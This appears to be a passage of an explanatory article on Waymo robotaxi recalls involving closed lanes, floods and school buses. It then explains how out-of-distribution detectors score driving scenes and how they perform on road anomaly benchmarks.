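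It's hard to tell whether the June software helped, because Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars came across before and after the update. There were thirteen entries in April and May and eleven in October and early November. If the cars met 200 closed lanes in the spring and 2,000 in the autumn, the rate of entry fell from 6.5% to about 0.6%, but if they met equal numbers, it barely changed. The recall documents start at October 1, possibly only because Waymo's review did, so there could also have been entries over the summer.

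The entries into closed lanes came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. We would expect this when every car in a fleet runs much the same software. If one car misreads a gap in the cones, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too, whereas human drivers differ and some will notice the mistake. One confusing layout can therefore cause several dangerous events within hours, unless the operator notices the first and warns the other cars.

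### A flooded road and a school bus

Another Waymo recall that spring involved a hazard the car had detected. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on into water that was too deep. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that cars may slow but not stop after detecting such a flood on roads with higher speed limits. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

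This system would have passed a test of whether it detected the flood, but it chose the wrong response. That choice is harder than it looks afterwards, because the car had detected only a possible danger. Most wet patches are shallow, and a car that stops for each of them on a 40 mph road may be hit from behind. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise when the car can still stop after a closer look, but this car didn't stop.

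As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars may operate, to keep them away from floods, as it did in November by taking them off freeways. It used weather-related controls and map changes, which it applied to the whole fleet on the day of the event. This kind of restriction works even if the car's detection and planning are both poor, but someone has to predict where the floods will be. The final remedy was still missing when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the agency told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

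Waymo's cars had similar trouble with school buses. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

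Waymo's other November 19 recall concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would normally remember the instruction while the officer was out of sight. An alarm that examines one frame at a time would be little use here, because a junction without a visible officer looks like any other junction. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on November 6.

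### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also points to its overall record over driverless miles. According to company figures cited by Potter, its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles.

If the comparison is fair, these numbers mean that people on the roads where Waymo operates have been much safer around its cars than around human drivers. They also put a limit on how much harm the cars can have caused in construction zones so far, because many serious crashes in closed lanes would have raised the total.

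They say very little about how dangerous a closed lane is for a Waymo car that meets one. An overall crash rate is an average of the rates in each kind of scene, weighted by how many miles the cars drive in it. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles everywhere, and a robotaxi has 0.18 on ordinary roads, which is 82% fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs past a closed lane, and that on those miles the robotaxi crashes at 100 times the human rate. Its overall rate is then

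0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.19,

and the company could still truthfully report 81% fewer injury crashes. These inputs are invented, but any scene that is rare enough will disappear into the average in the same way.

Most of the miles in Waymo's figures probably come from streets slower than freeways, because the company expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, according to the Associated Press.

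Crash rates also leave out near misses. A car that drives through a work zone at speed and hits nobody adds nothing to the count, whether the workers were 50 metres away or had just stepped back. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that an entry is safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven independent entries would all avoid one about 5% of the time. The entries probably weren't independent, since at least three happened on the same day, which makes the evidence even weaker.

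Human drivers also enter closed lanes, possibly more often per mile than Waymo's cars. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a comparison, which would require the number of closures each group passed and the number it entered.

### Gaps in the public record

The filings don't support reading these events as failures of out-of-distribution detection, because Waymo doesn't disclose in them whether the scenes lay outside its training data. That data almost certainly included construction zones in general. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset already contained some in 2025, although nothing public shows which data the robotaxis' software was trained on. The layouts in Phoenix and the Bay Area may have been rare, or they may have been fairly ordinary and the system misread them.

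The filings also contain no reference to an OOD detector or a conformal method. The June software slows the car when it detects that the car "may be in a construction zone", so the system must have some way of handling uncertain detections. A classifier trained on work zones could do this, but it would help only with zones resembling its training examples. The system could also include a general score for unfamiliar scenes. Waymo describes the improvement as better "recognition of freeway construction zones", which fits a classifier better, but this is a guess from a few words.

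The cars' logs would probably show whether the system detected the cones before each car crossed them, and whether the planner overrode any alarm.

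## How OOD detectors score a scene

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data alone, often so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and 5% cause false alarms. They can also set it with conformal methods, which a later section covers. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. Most scores come from image classification, so the examples below start with a small classifier that distinguishes vans, cyclists and pedestrians.

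### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the confidence that a classifier already computes. If f_k is the network's output for class k, called a logit, this maximum softmax probability is

max_k e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j),

and the alarm goes off when it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They also warned that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence when taken alone.

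Confidence can stay close to 100% on strange inputs, as an earlier section explained, but it can also be low on familiar ones. If the classifier had a fourth class for small trucks, a vehicle halfway between a van and a truck might get a logit of 8 for each, and its top probability would be about 50% even though nothing about it is new. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), using familiar photographs that people had given several correct labels. Scores based on logits ranked a random unfamiliar photograph as stranger than one of these only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

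Using the largest logit as the score keeps similar classes from lowering each other's scores, so the halfway vehicle still gets an 8. Another refinement, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence. This shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

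E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k),

and the alarm goes off when it is high. Suppose a van gives the logits (10, 2, 1) and an excavator gives (3, −5, −6). In both cases the top logit leads the others by 8 and 9. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−8) + e^(−9)), or 0.9995, both times. The energies are about −10 and −3, and a threshold of −6 separates them. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

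Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of training images, because each step raises the correct logit and lowers the others by the same total amount, and the energy depends mostly on the largest logit. But nothing in ordinary training raises the energy of images outside the training set. Adding 7 to every logit would lower the energy by 7 without changing the probabilities or the training loss.

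Energy can fail as well. If the excavator's wheels and bodywork strongly activate the features that the network uses for vans, its logits might be (12, 1, 0), and its energy of −12 would make it look more familiar than the van. A distant cyclist at dusk might get (2, 1, 0), which gives an energy of −2.4 and a false alarm. The theorem by Hein and colleagues applies here too, because the energy falls without limit if any logit keeps growing with distance from the training data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, softmax ranked a random photograph of a texture as stranger than a random familiar image 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for energy, although energy did better on most of the other test sets.

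### Distance between features

Logits keep only part of what the network has computed. The last hidden layer produces a feature vector z, and the logits are a linear function of it, Wz. With 512 features and three classes, at least 509 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the logits. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot, because a score based only on logits can't detect an unfamiliar input that happens to give confident logits.

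Feature scores measure how far z lies from the features of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μ_c of the training features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

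min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the mean in only the first feature has a squared distance of (3/3)² = 1, which is ordinary. If the input is instead 3 units away in only the second feature, the squared distance is (3/0.5)² = 36.

Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers, since early layers respond to textures and edges that the last layer may discard. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the basic score caught 54.5% of a set of house-number photographs, and the combined score caught 91.5%.

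Later versions first scale every feature vector to length 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that this stops the score from depending on the vector's length. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the scaled version and also uses how much an input's distances to the classes differ.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this statistically and found that they were not normally distributed. Their alternative stores the scaled features of all the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th nearest stored ones. They used k = 50 for a dataset with ten classes. This method works for a cloud of any shape, and a single odd training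 image close to the new image can't make the new image look familiar.

Neither distance helps if the network has learned the wrong features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time. An excavator could overlap with trucks for the same reason. Irrelevant features can also make detection worse. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated one particular set of unfamiliar images improved detection of that set by more than ten percentage points on average. It made detection of other sets worse, so engineers would need to know what the car will meet before they could choose the directions.

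Li and colleagues' results rule out any general guarantee that a classifier can detect OOD inputs. They conclude that using one for this purpose is misguided from the start, but a feature score can still work on inputs that differ in ways the classifier had to learn anyway. Its usefulness for a car therefore depends on which unfamiliar things the car meets.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the data determined the answer, and may differ elsewhere. The usual score separates disagreement from plain ambiguity. If p_1 to p_M are the networks' probabilities and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the score is

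H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m).

Suppose two networks classify a vehicle as a van or a truck. If both give 50% to each class, the two terms are equal and the score is 0, because the predictions are uncertain but identical. If one gives 99% to van and the other 99% to truck, the average is still 50% each, but each network's own uncertainty is low. The score is then 0.693 − 0.056, or about 0.64.

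Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as familiar data grows. With unlimited data, all the networks would learn the same function and agree on the excavator too, even though it would be just as unfamiliar. The two kinds of uncertainty in the formula are also often hard to separate in practice because they tend to rise together, as Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*.

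### Reconstruction error

A network trained to reconstruct images of ordinary streets may reconstruct an unfamiliar object badly, so some detectors use its reconstruction error as the score. In the basic version, the network compresses an image x and reconstructs it as x̂, and the score is the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖².

One version for driving starts from the segmentation map. Suppose the segmentation network labels a tyre on the road as road. A generator trained to produce street scenes from such maps will put asphalt there, so the tyre appears as a difference between the generated image and the photograph. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) traces this idea through a series of detectors and explains why simply subtracting one image from the other is not enough. The generator may give a parked car the wrong colour or make the whole street brighter, and every such difference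 could cause a false alarm. Later versions train another network to ignore harmless differences, or reconstruct only the road surface.

Newer detectors use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise. The detector adds noise to the photograph, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the image has changed. If the model reproduces an unfamiliar object accurately, such as a tyre lying in the road, the change is small and the detector misses the object.

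### Density models and the house numbers

A density model tries to learn p(x), the probability density of the training images, directly. Low density should then mean an unfamiliar input, and the method needs no classes at all. In a normalizing flow, a reversible network g turns each image x into a vector g(x) with a simple bell-shaped distribution p_z, so that

log p(x) = log p_z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|.

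The last term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow-based density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model's density was about 2^3300 times higher for a typical house number than for a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of density model showed the same effect, and averaging five flows didn't remove it. Images of one uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits.

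A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and fits its training data perfectly. Foreign data has the same mean but a variance of only 0.5. The expected log density in each dimension is a constant minus half the data's variance, so it is higher for the foreign data by 0.25, or 768 over all the dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, and the foreign points lie closer to it, about 39 units away compared with about 55 (the square root of 3,072) for the training points. Training points almost never fall that close because there is so little volume near the centre.

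Nalisnick and colleagues found much the same relationship in the real images. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in one of them), so they "sit inside of" the training set. The researchers derived the result using a rough approximation for a restricted type of flow. It predicted that turning images greyer would make the model rate them as more likely, which they confirmed. A car's density model might therefore rate a foggy road or a covered camera as more normal than a busy street.

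Researchers have tried to correct for this in several ways. In the example, testing whether a point lies about 55 units out, rather than at most 55 units out, would catch the foreign data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes methods that divide the density by that of a second, more general model, or adjust for how well an ordinary image format such as PNG compresses the picture. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image can vary and still look natural. Simple images have few such directions, so a model can give them high density even though they account for almost none of its total probability.

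Li and colleagues object that even a perfect estimate of p(x) would not be enough to detect OOD inputs. Whether x came from a different distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and estimating the numerator requires some assumption about what OOD inputs look like.

### Training with artificial outliers

Training with outliers supplies that assumption through examples. In outlier exposure, a classifier learns to label familiar images and is also trained to give every class equal probability on a separate set of outliers. Liu and colleagues' version penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. For driving, engineers often cut objects out of general photo collections and paste them into street scenes. Some methods create outliers without extra photographs, for example by sampling features from the edges of each class, where training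 examples are sparse.

This often improves detection greatly, but what the detector learns depends on the chosen outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the energy version, when ideally trained, is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training images from those outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unseen" class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A driving detector trained on pasted sofas and dogs may react to lost cargo but still treat an arrow board as an ordinary sign.

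This training can also make a network worse at its ordinary task. When Shoeb and colleagues trained two segmentation systems this way, the overlap between predicted and true regions on familiar classes fell by 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points. Training a network to be uncertain about anything unusual can also make it uncertain about familiar objects in changed conditions, such as a van in the rain. Li and colleagues found a larger loss on familiar objects in changed conditions, with accuracy falling by more than 10%.

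### Pixels, masks and lidar points

A car needs to know where a strange object is as well as whether there is one. Segmentation computes logits for every pixel, so softmax and energy scores can form a map over the image. An image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels gives about 2.1 million scores. These maps tend to be patchy. Pixels on the border between a van and the road are ambiguous, so familiar objects can get thin outlines of false alarms. Some systems smooth the map or train a second model to discard high-scoring regions that are probably harmless.

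*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies nearest neighbours at each image location. It compares the features there with a library of features from the training images and averages the distances to the k closest entries.

Segmentation by masks gives cleaner regions. A network called Mask2Former proposes a set of regions, each with a mask m_i that says how strongly each pixel belongs to it and a probability p_i(k) for each class k. For one pixel, the support for class k is

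q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i.

The score RbA, short for "rejected by all", is −Σ_k tanh(q_k), where tanh flattens large values. If a van pixel belongs to a mask with strength 0.98, and the network gives that mask a 95% probability of being a van, then q for the van class is 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93 and the score is about −0.73. If an excavator pixel belongs to a mask with strength 0.9 and only a 10% probability of being a truck, with the rest assigned to "no object", the score is about −0.09. This higher score marks the excavator as unfamiliar, because q is small for every known class. But if the network gives the mask a 90% probability of being a truck, the score is low and the detector treats the excavator as familiar.

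*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that lidar scans are sparse and incomplete. Suppose a lidar takes a reading every 0.2 degrees. At 10 metres, neighbouring readings are 3.5 centimetres apart, so eight or nine fit across a cone 30 centimetres wide. At 50 metres only one or two fit, so even a familiar cone may look strange to the detector.

Researchers have applied softmax, Mahalanobis and density scores to objects in lidar data. A score that applies only to detected boxes can't flag an object the detector missed. Grouping lidar points by position, as in the CODA tests, can find such objects, but each group then needs its own score.

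### Whole scenes and predicted paths

To score a whole frame, a detector can average the features over the image and measure how far the result is from the averages of the training frames. This works best for changes that affect every part of the picture, such as snow. An excavator that covers 2% of the image contributes only 2% of the average, so its effect may be smaller than ordinary differences between streets.

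A run-time monitor can also compare parts of the driving system with each other. Yatbaz and colleagues describe monitors that raise an alarm when object detection and tracking don't match, for example when a cyclist disappears from the list of detected boxes while the tracker still predicts one. This check doesn't need a model of familiar scenes, but it assumes that most of the system's decisions are right, and it fails if the detector and the tracker both miss the cyclist at the same time. Other monitors use stored records of what happened earlier in similar conditions, so they depend on the car having driven in such conditions before.

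Ensembles can also score a scene by the spread of their predicted paths. The spread is small if five predicted positions for the van three seconds from now are within half a metre of each other, but it grows to several metres if two of the predictors put the van in the closed lane. If all five learned to continue old paths, they will agree on the wrong path and the spread will still be small.

Unlike a single-image classifier, a path predictor can be checked against what happens shortly afterwards. The car can compare where it expected a van to be with where the van went. This takes almost no compute, but the car has to wait for the van to move, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in a second.

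### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Models trained on enormous collections of images may have learned features that a driving network lacks. PixOOD takes features from one such model, DINOv2, and models how they vary within each familiar class, without training on outliers. Other detectors use SAM, which outlines any object given its position. They take the highest-scoring points on an ordinary detector's score map, or boxes drawn around those points, and SAM turns them into clean masks. Shoeb and colleagues point out that SAM won't recover an object that the ordinary detector missed. A 2025 detector from Shoeb's group uses SAM's internal features directly and doesn't need an ordinary detector first.

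Vision-language models such as CLIP place pictures and phrases in the same feature space, so a detector can compare part of an image with "a van", "a cyclist" and the other known classes, and flag it if none of them matches well. Zhao and colleagues compare ten driving detectors built on pretrained models, and only one uses text. It groups unknown objects across frames and lets a person search for them with a phrase, which is more useful for sorting recordings than for deciding when to brake. Zhao and colleagues suggest describing the familiar environment in words, such as city or off-road driving, because nobody can describe an unknown object in advance.

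A pretrained model has probably trained on many excavators, even if the driving models haven't. The detector therefore has to compare the excavator with the car's own class list or training data. A vision-language model could also be asked directly whether the lane is closed, but that would test for one named hazard rather than for unfamiliarity. In the ROADWork tests, LLaVA also described objects in work zones that weren't there.

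### Computing time

A car that processes ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for each frame, and detection, prediction and planning need most of that time. The table compares the extra computation each score requires.

| Score | Extra work per frame |
|---|---|
| Softmax, largest logit, energy | A few sums over the logits |
| ODIN | One pass backwards through the network and another forwards |
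| Mahalanobis distance | Multiplying the features by a stored matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | A search through stored training features |
| Ensemble of five networks | Four more full passes |
| Reconstruction | A generator and a comparison |
| Density model | A pass through a separate model |
| Outlier training | Little or none; the cost is in training |
| RbA | Simple sums, if the car already runs a mask network |
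| Large pretrained models | A pass through another large network |

Sun and colleagues note that modern software can find approximate neighbours in milliseconds, even among billions of images. But a map of features needs a separate search for each image location. With 8,192 locations and a library of 100,000 features, comparing every pair means computing about 819 million distances per frame. Storing a million vectors of 512 four-byte numbers takes about 2 gigabytes of memory.

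Shoeb and colleagues consider reconstruction hard to run in real time because segmentation, painting and comparison must run one after another. They call several mask-based detectors impractical on a car because the underlying network has about 200 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether large pretrained models can run on a car's limited hardware.

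A slow detector could run once a second instead of on every frame. This would be dangerous if a tyre lay 20 metres ahead, but it might be enough for roadworks visible from 200 metres away.

### Familiar cones in an unfamiliar arrangement

Suppose ten cones stand in a row along the kerb, and a crew then moves them into a diagonal line across the lane. Each cone's crop looks much as it did before. If each has an energy near −10, all ten are below the threshold of −6 and count as in-distribution, and so does their average. A score computed only from the crops barely changes, because it doesn't use the cones' positions. More training data or a larger ensemble wouldn't fix this.

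Pixel and mask scores depend partly on the surroundings, but the correct labels are still "cone" and "road" in both scenes, so ordinary training does not teach the network to treat the diagonal of cones as unusual. Reconstruction has the same weakness. The segmentation map shows cones across the lane, so the generator draws them there and the result matches the photograph.

To notice the change, a detector needs the positions of the cones relative to each other and to the lane. But if it compared that layout with those in the training data, almost every work zone would look new. If ten cones can stand in any of 20 places, there are 184,756 arrangements. The training set will contain very few of them, and many of the others call for the same driving. A detector that treats every new arrangement as unfamiliar will keep stopping the car unnecessarily.

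A narrower check tests whether the line of cones crosses the car's planned path. This could work on layouts that never appeared in training. The check has to treat the row as a barrier, because a car two metres wide fits between cones three metres apart, and the Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove through such gaps. It also relies on a prewritten rule about cones, so it would miss a lane closed only by a parked lorry and a worker with a paddle.

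## What benchmark results show about OOD detectors

Researchers compare OOD detectors on images in which people have marked the unfamiliar objects. The best detectors now find nearly all the marked pixels on the standard road benchmarks with very few false alarms. It is hard to predict how a car would behave from these scores, partly because of how the measures work and partly because unfamiliar objects are much rarer on the road than in a test set.

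### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

Suppose a detector scores ten frames by how strange they look. Eight are familiar, one shows a tyre in the road and one shows an excavator. The detector ranks the tyre frame as the strangest and the excavator frame fourth, with two familiar frames between them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD frame scores higher than a random familiar one. Two OOD frames and eight familiar ones make 16 pairs. The tyre scores higher than all eight familiar frames and the excavator scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

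Average precision measures how many of the alarms are real. Each time we reach an OOD frame going down the list, we compute the share of frames so far that are OOD. That share is 1/1 at the tyre and 2/4 at the excavator, so the average precision is 75%.

FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD items. With only two OOD items, the detector has to catch both, which causes false alarms on two of the eight familiar frames, or 25%.

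If the test had 80 familiar frames with the same spread of scores, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same. But 20 familiar frames would rank between the tyre and the excavator, and average precision would fall to (1/1 + 2/22)/2, or about 55%. Average precision depends on how common OOD items are in the test set, and it would be lower still on a real road, where they are rarer.

Most road benchmarks apply these measures to pixels instead of frames, so large objects dominate. If one object fills 40% of an image and four others fill 0.5% each, a detector can miss all four small objects and still catch 95% of the OOD pixels. Many benchmarks therefore also report a mean F1 score, which counts whole objects. For a given required overlap between the marked and detected regions, it is

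F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false regions and FN the number of objects missed. The benchmark then averages this over several required overlaps.

Counting objects requires a threshold. *AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for driving, uses the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set. SegmentMeIfYouCan, described below, also uses the test labels to choose a threshold. Shoeb and colleagues object that engineers rarely have enough labelled OOD objects to find the best threshold for a real car. They add that the practice hides the fact that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds.

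### The road benchmarks and their objects

Most of these detectors are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes with 19 standard classes. The benchmarks test whether the detectors flag objects outside those classes.

| Test set | Images | Unfamiliar objects | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 objects in 7 categories | German streets in clear weather |
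| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Animals and household items | Pasted into Cityscapes images |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | A selection from LostAndFound | Real street scenes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 262 objects in 26 categories | Web photographs from around the world |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 388 objects in 31 categories | Swiss and German roads, some at night or in snow |

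The original LostAndFound dataset (2016) labelled children and bicycles as anomalies even though Cityscapes contains both. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) removed these images and other labelling mistakes to make the NoKnown version. They also note that many images come from the same few videos, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Shoeb and colleagues leave Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because its pasted objects resemble the artificial outliers that many detectors train on.

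In the anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, an anomaly can be anywhere in the image and is often large, such as an animal or an unusual vehicle. The obstacle track uses small objects on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and detectors are scored only on the road area. Chan and colleagues keep the test labels private, so developers can't tune a detector to them.

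These benchmarks cover little of what a car encounters in a construction zone. Zhao and colleagues report that RoadAnomaly, the 2019 set of 60 web photographs from which the anomaly track was developed, includes some construction equipment. The obstacle track counts anything surrounded by drivable road as an obstacle, so a cone in the lane would count even if the detector had been trained to recognize cones. But the labels mark only objects, so a detector could outline ten cones perfectly without detecting that they close the lane.

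In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) address part of this problem by changing the training data. They argue that detectors learn to look for strange textures and so overlook familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane. They therefore took background objects from Cityscapes images and placed them on the road. After people removed implausible results, such as floating objects, more than 6,000 training images remained. Training on these images teaches a network that a bin doesn't belong in the lane, but it probably teaches little about rows of cones because the objects are placed at random positions.

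### Results on small obstacles and large anomalies

Shoeb and colleagues compared 25 versions of detectors on the obstacle track. The table gives six of them, in per cent.

| Detector | Average precision | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, trained with outliers | 95.12 | 0.08 | 57.44 |
| UNO | 93.19 | 0.16 | 77.65 |
| LR | 92.00 | 0.20 | 78.40 |
| PixOOD | 88.90 | 0.30 | 50.82 |
| Softmax | 15.72 | 16.60 | 6.25 |
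| Ensemble | 1.06 | 77.20 | 1.28 |

UNO adds a class for outliers to the mask network that RbA uses. LR takes a region's features from SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, and compares how likely they are under a model of outliers and under a model of familiar objects. RbA is the best of the three at sorting pixels, but UNO and LR are much better at finding whole objects. The mismatch between pixel and object results is even larger on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where LR has the highest F1 of all, 72.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. LR evidently gives more than 5% of the obstacle pixels the lowest possible score, so it can't catch 95% of them without flagging the entire road.

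RbA's false-positive rate of 0.08% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it doesn't show how often the car would have a false alarm. Each image has about 810,000 familiar road pixels, so the rate amounts to an average of about 650 false pixels per image, while the average obstacle has about 2,100 pixels. The car would have a false alarm on every frame if the false pixels formed one patch in each image, but very few false alarms if they were all in a few images.

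Much of the progress since the softmax baseline comes from better networks and from training with outliers. Shoeb and colleagues applied simple scores to a network built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. Without outlier training, the largest logit gave an FPR95 of 4.26% on the obstacle track, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities gave 4.27%. Training with outliers reduced the entropy score's FPR95 to 0.99%.

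By 2026 the leading scores were close together. Mu and colleagues report an average precision of 96.59% on the anomaly track, compared with 96.33% for UNO, and an FPR95 of 2.51%, compared with 1.98%. Zhao and colleagues list an FPR95 of 1.04% for S2M, an earlier detector that prompts SAM with boxes around suspicious regions. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.89% without any retraining or artificial outliers. The track has only 100 images, so a single image full of false alarms would add about one percentage point to FPR95, and a different set of images could easily change the ranking. Shoeb and colleagues consider the available benchmarks saturated and call for new ones with moving objects, partly hidden objects and more sensors.

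On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the new detector by Mu and colleagues has an average precision of 77.81%, far below PixOOD's 93.55%. They attribute the lower score to the detector's reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

Distance scores do badly on these benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 86.99% for the Mahalanobis score on the anomaly track, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also reports poor results for it on both tracks. But researchers have also tested nine detectors on whole driving images, real and simulated, under three artificial weather changes and four adversarial attacks, which alter pixels to fool a network. Distance scores did best in that test, density models were close behind, and detectors based on reconstruction were less consistent. The two findings are compatible, because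 fog changes the features of the whole image while a tyre changes only a few of them. A car would need to detect both, but the ranking from one kind of test doesn't carry over to the other.

### Other countries, bad weather and damaged cameras

Detectors can also fail when the familiar part of the scene changes. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) compares detectors on ISSU, a benchmark of Indian road scenes. On the same Indian test set, UNO's FPR95 on the road surface was 1.2% when it was trained on Indian roads and 90.8% when it was trained on Cityscapes. RbA's rate rose from 1.7% to 68.9%. The rate for PixOOD, which uses fixed DINOv2 features and no outliers, rose only from 4.3% to 5.1%.

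FPR95 makes the collapse look somewhat worse than it was. It jumps once a detector completely misses just over 5% of the OOD pixels, and Vojíř and colleagues note that detectors built on mask networks miss some thin objects altogether. UNO's average precision fell less, from 94.0% to 66.3%. Still, an operator moving such a detector to a new country would need to retest it there.

PixOOD gives steady results but is far too slow to run on every frame. It takes about 4.7 seconds to process an image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels at its best setting, and 1.2 seconds at a faster one.

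The main benchmarks contain little bad weather. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra images of obstacles at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but excluded them from their experiments because the conditions were so different. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* adds artificial fog to LostAndFound to test an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar condition together.

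Changes in the camera can also affect a detector. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024) tested leading detectors on driving images with sensor damage, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur. Every detector had weaknesses. Changing a single pixel, as happens when a sensor ages, could noticeably change a detector's performance. Engineers would therefore have to retest a detector as the car's cameras wear out, even if the roads stay familiar.

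### False alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD frames, raises false alarms on 5% of familiar frames, and meets one OOD frame in 10,000. In a million frames there are 100 OOD frames and 999,900 familiar ones. The detector raises 95 real alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of frames that are OOD, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

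dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

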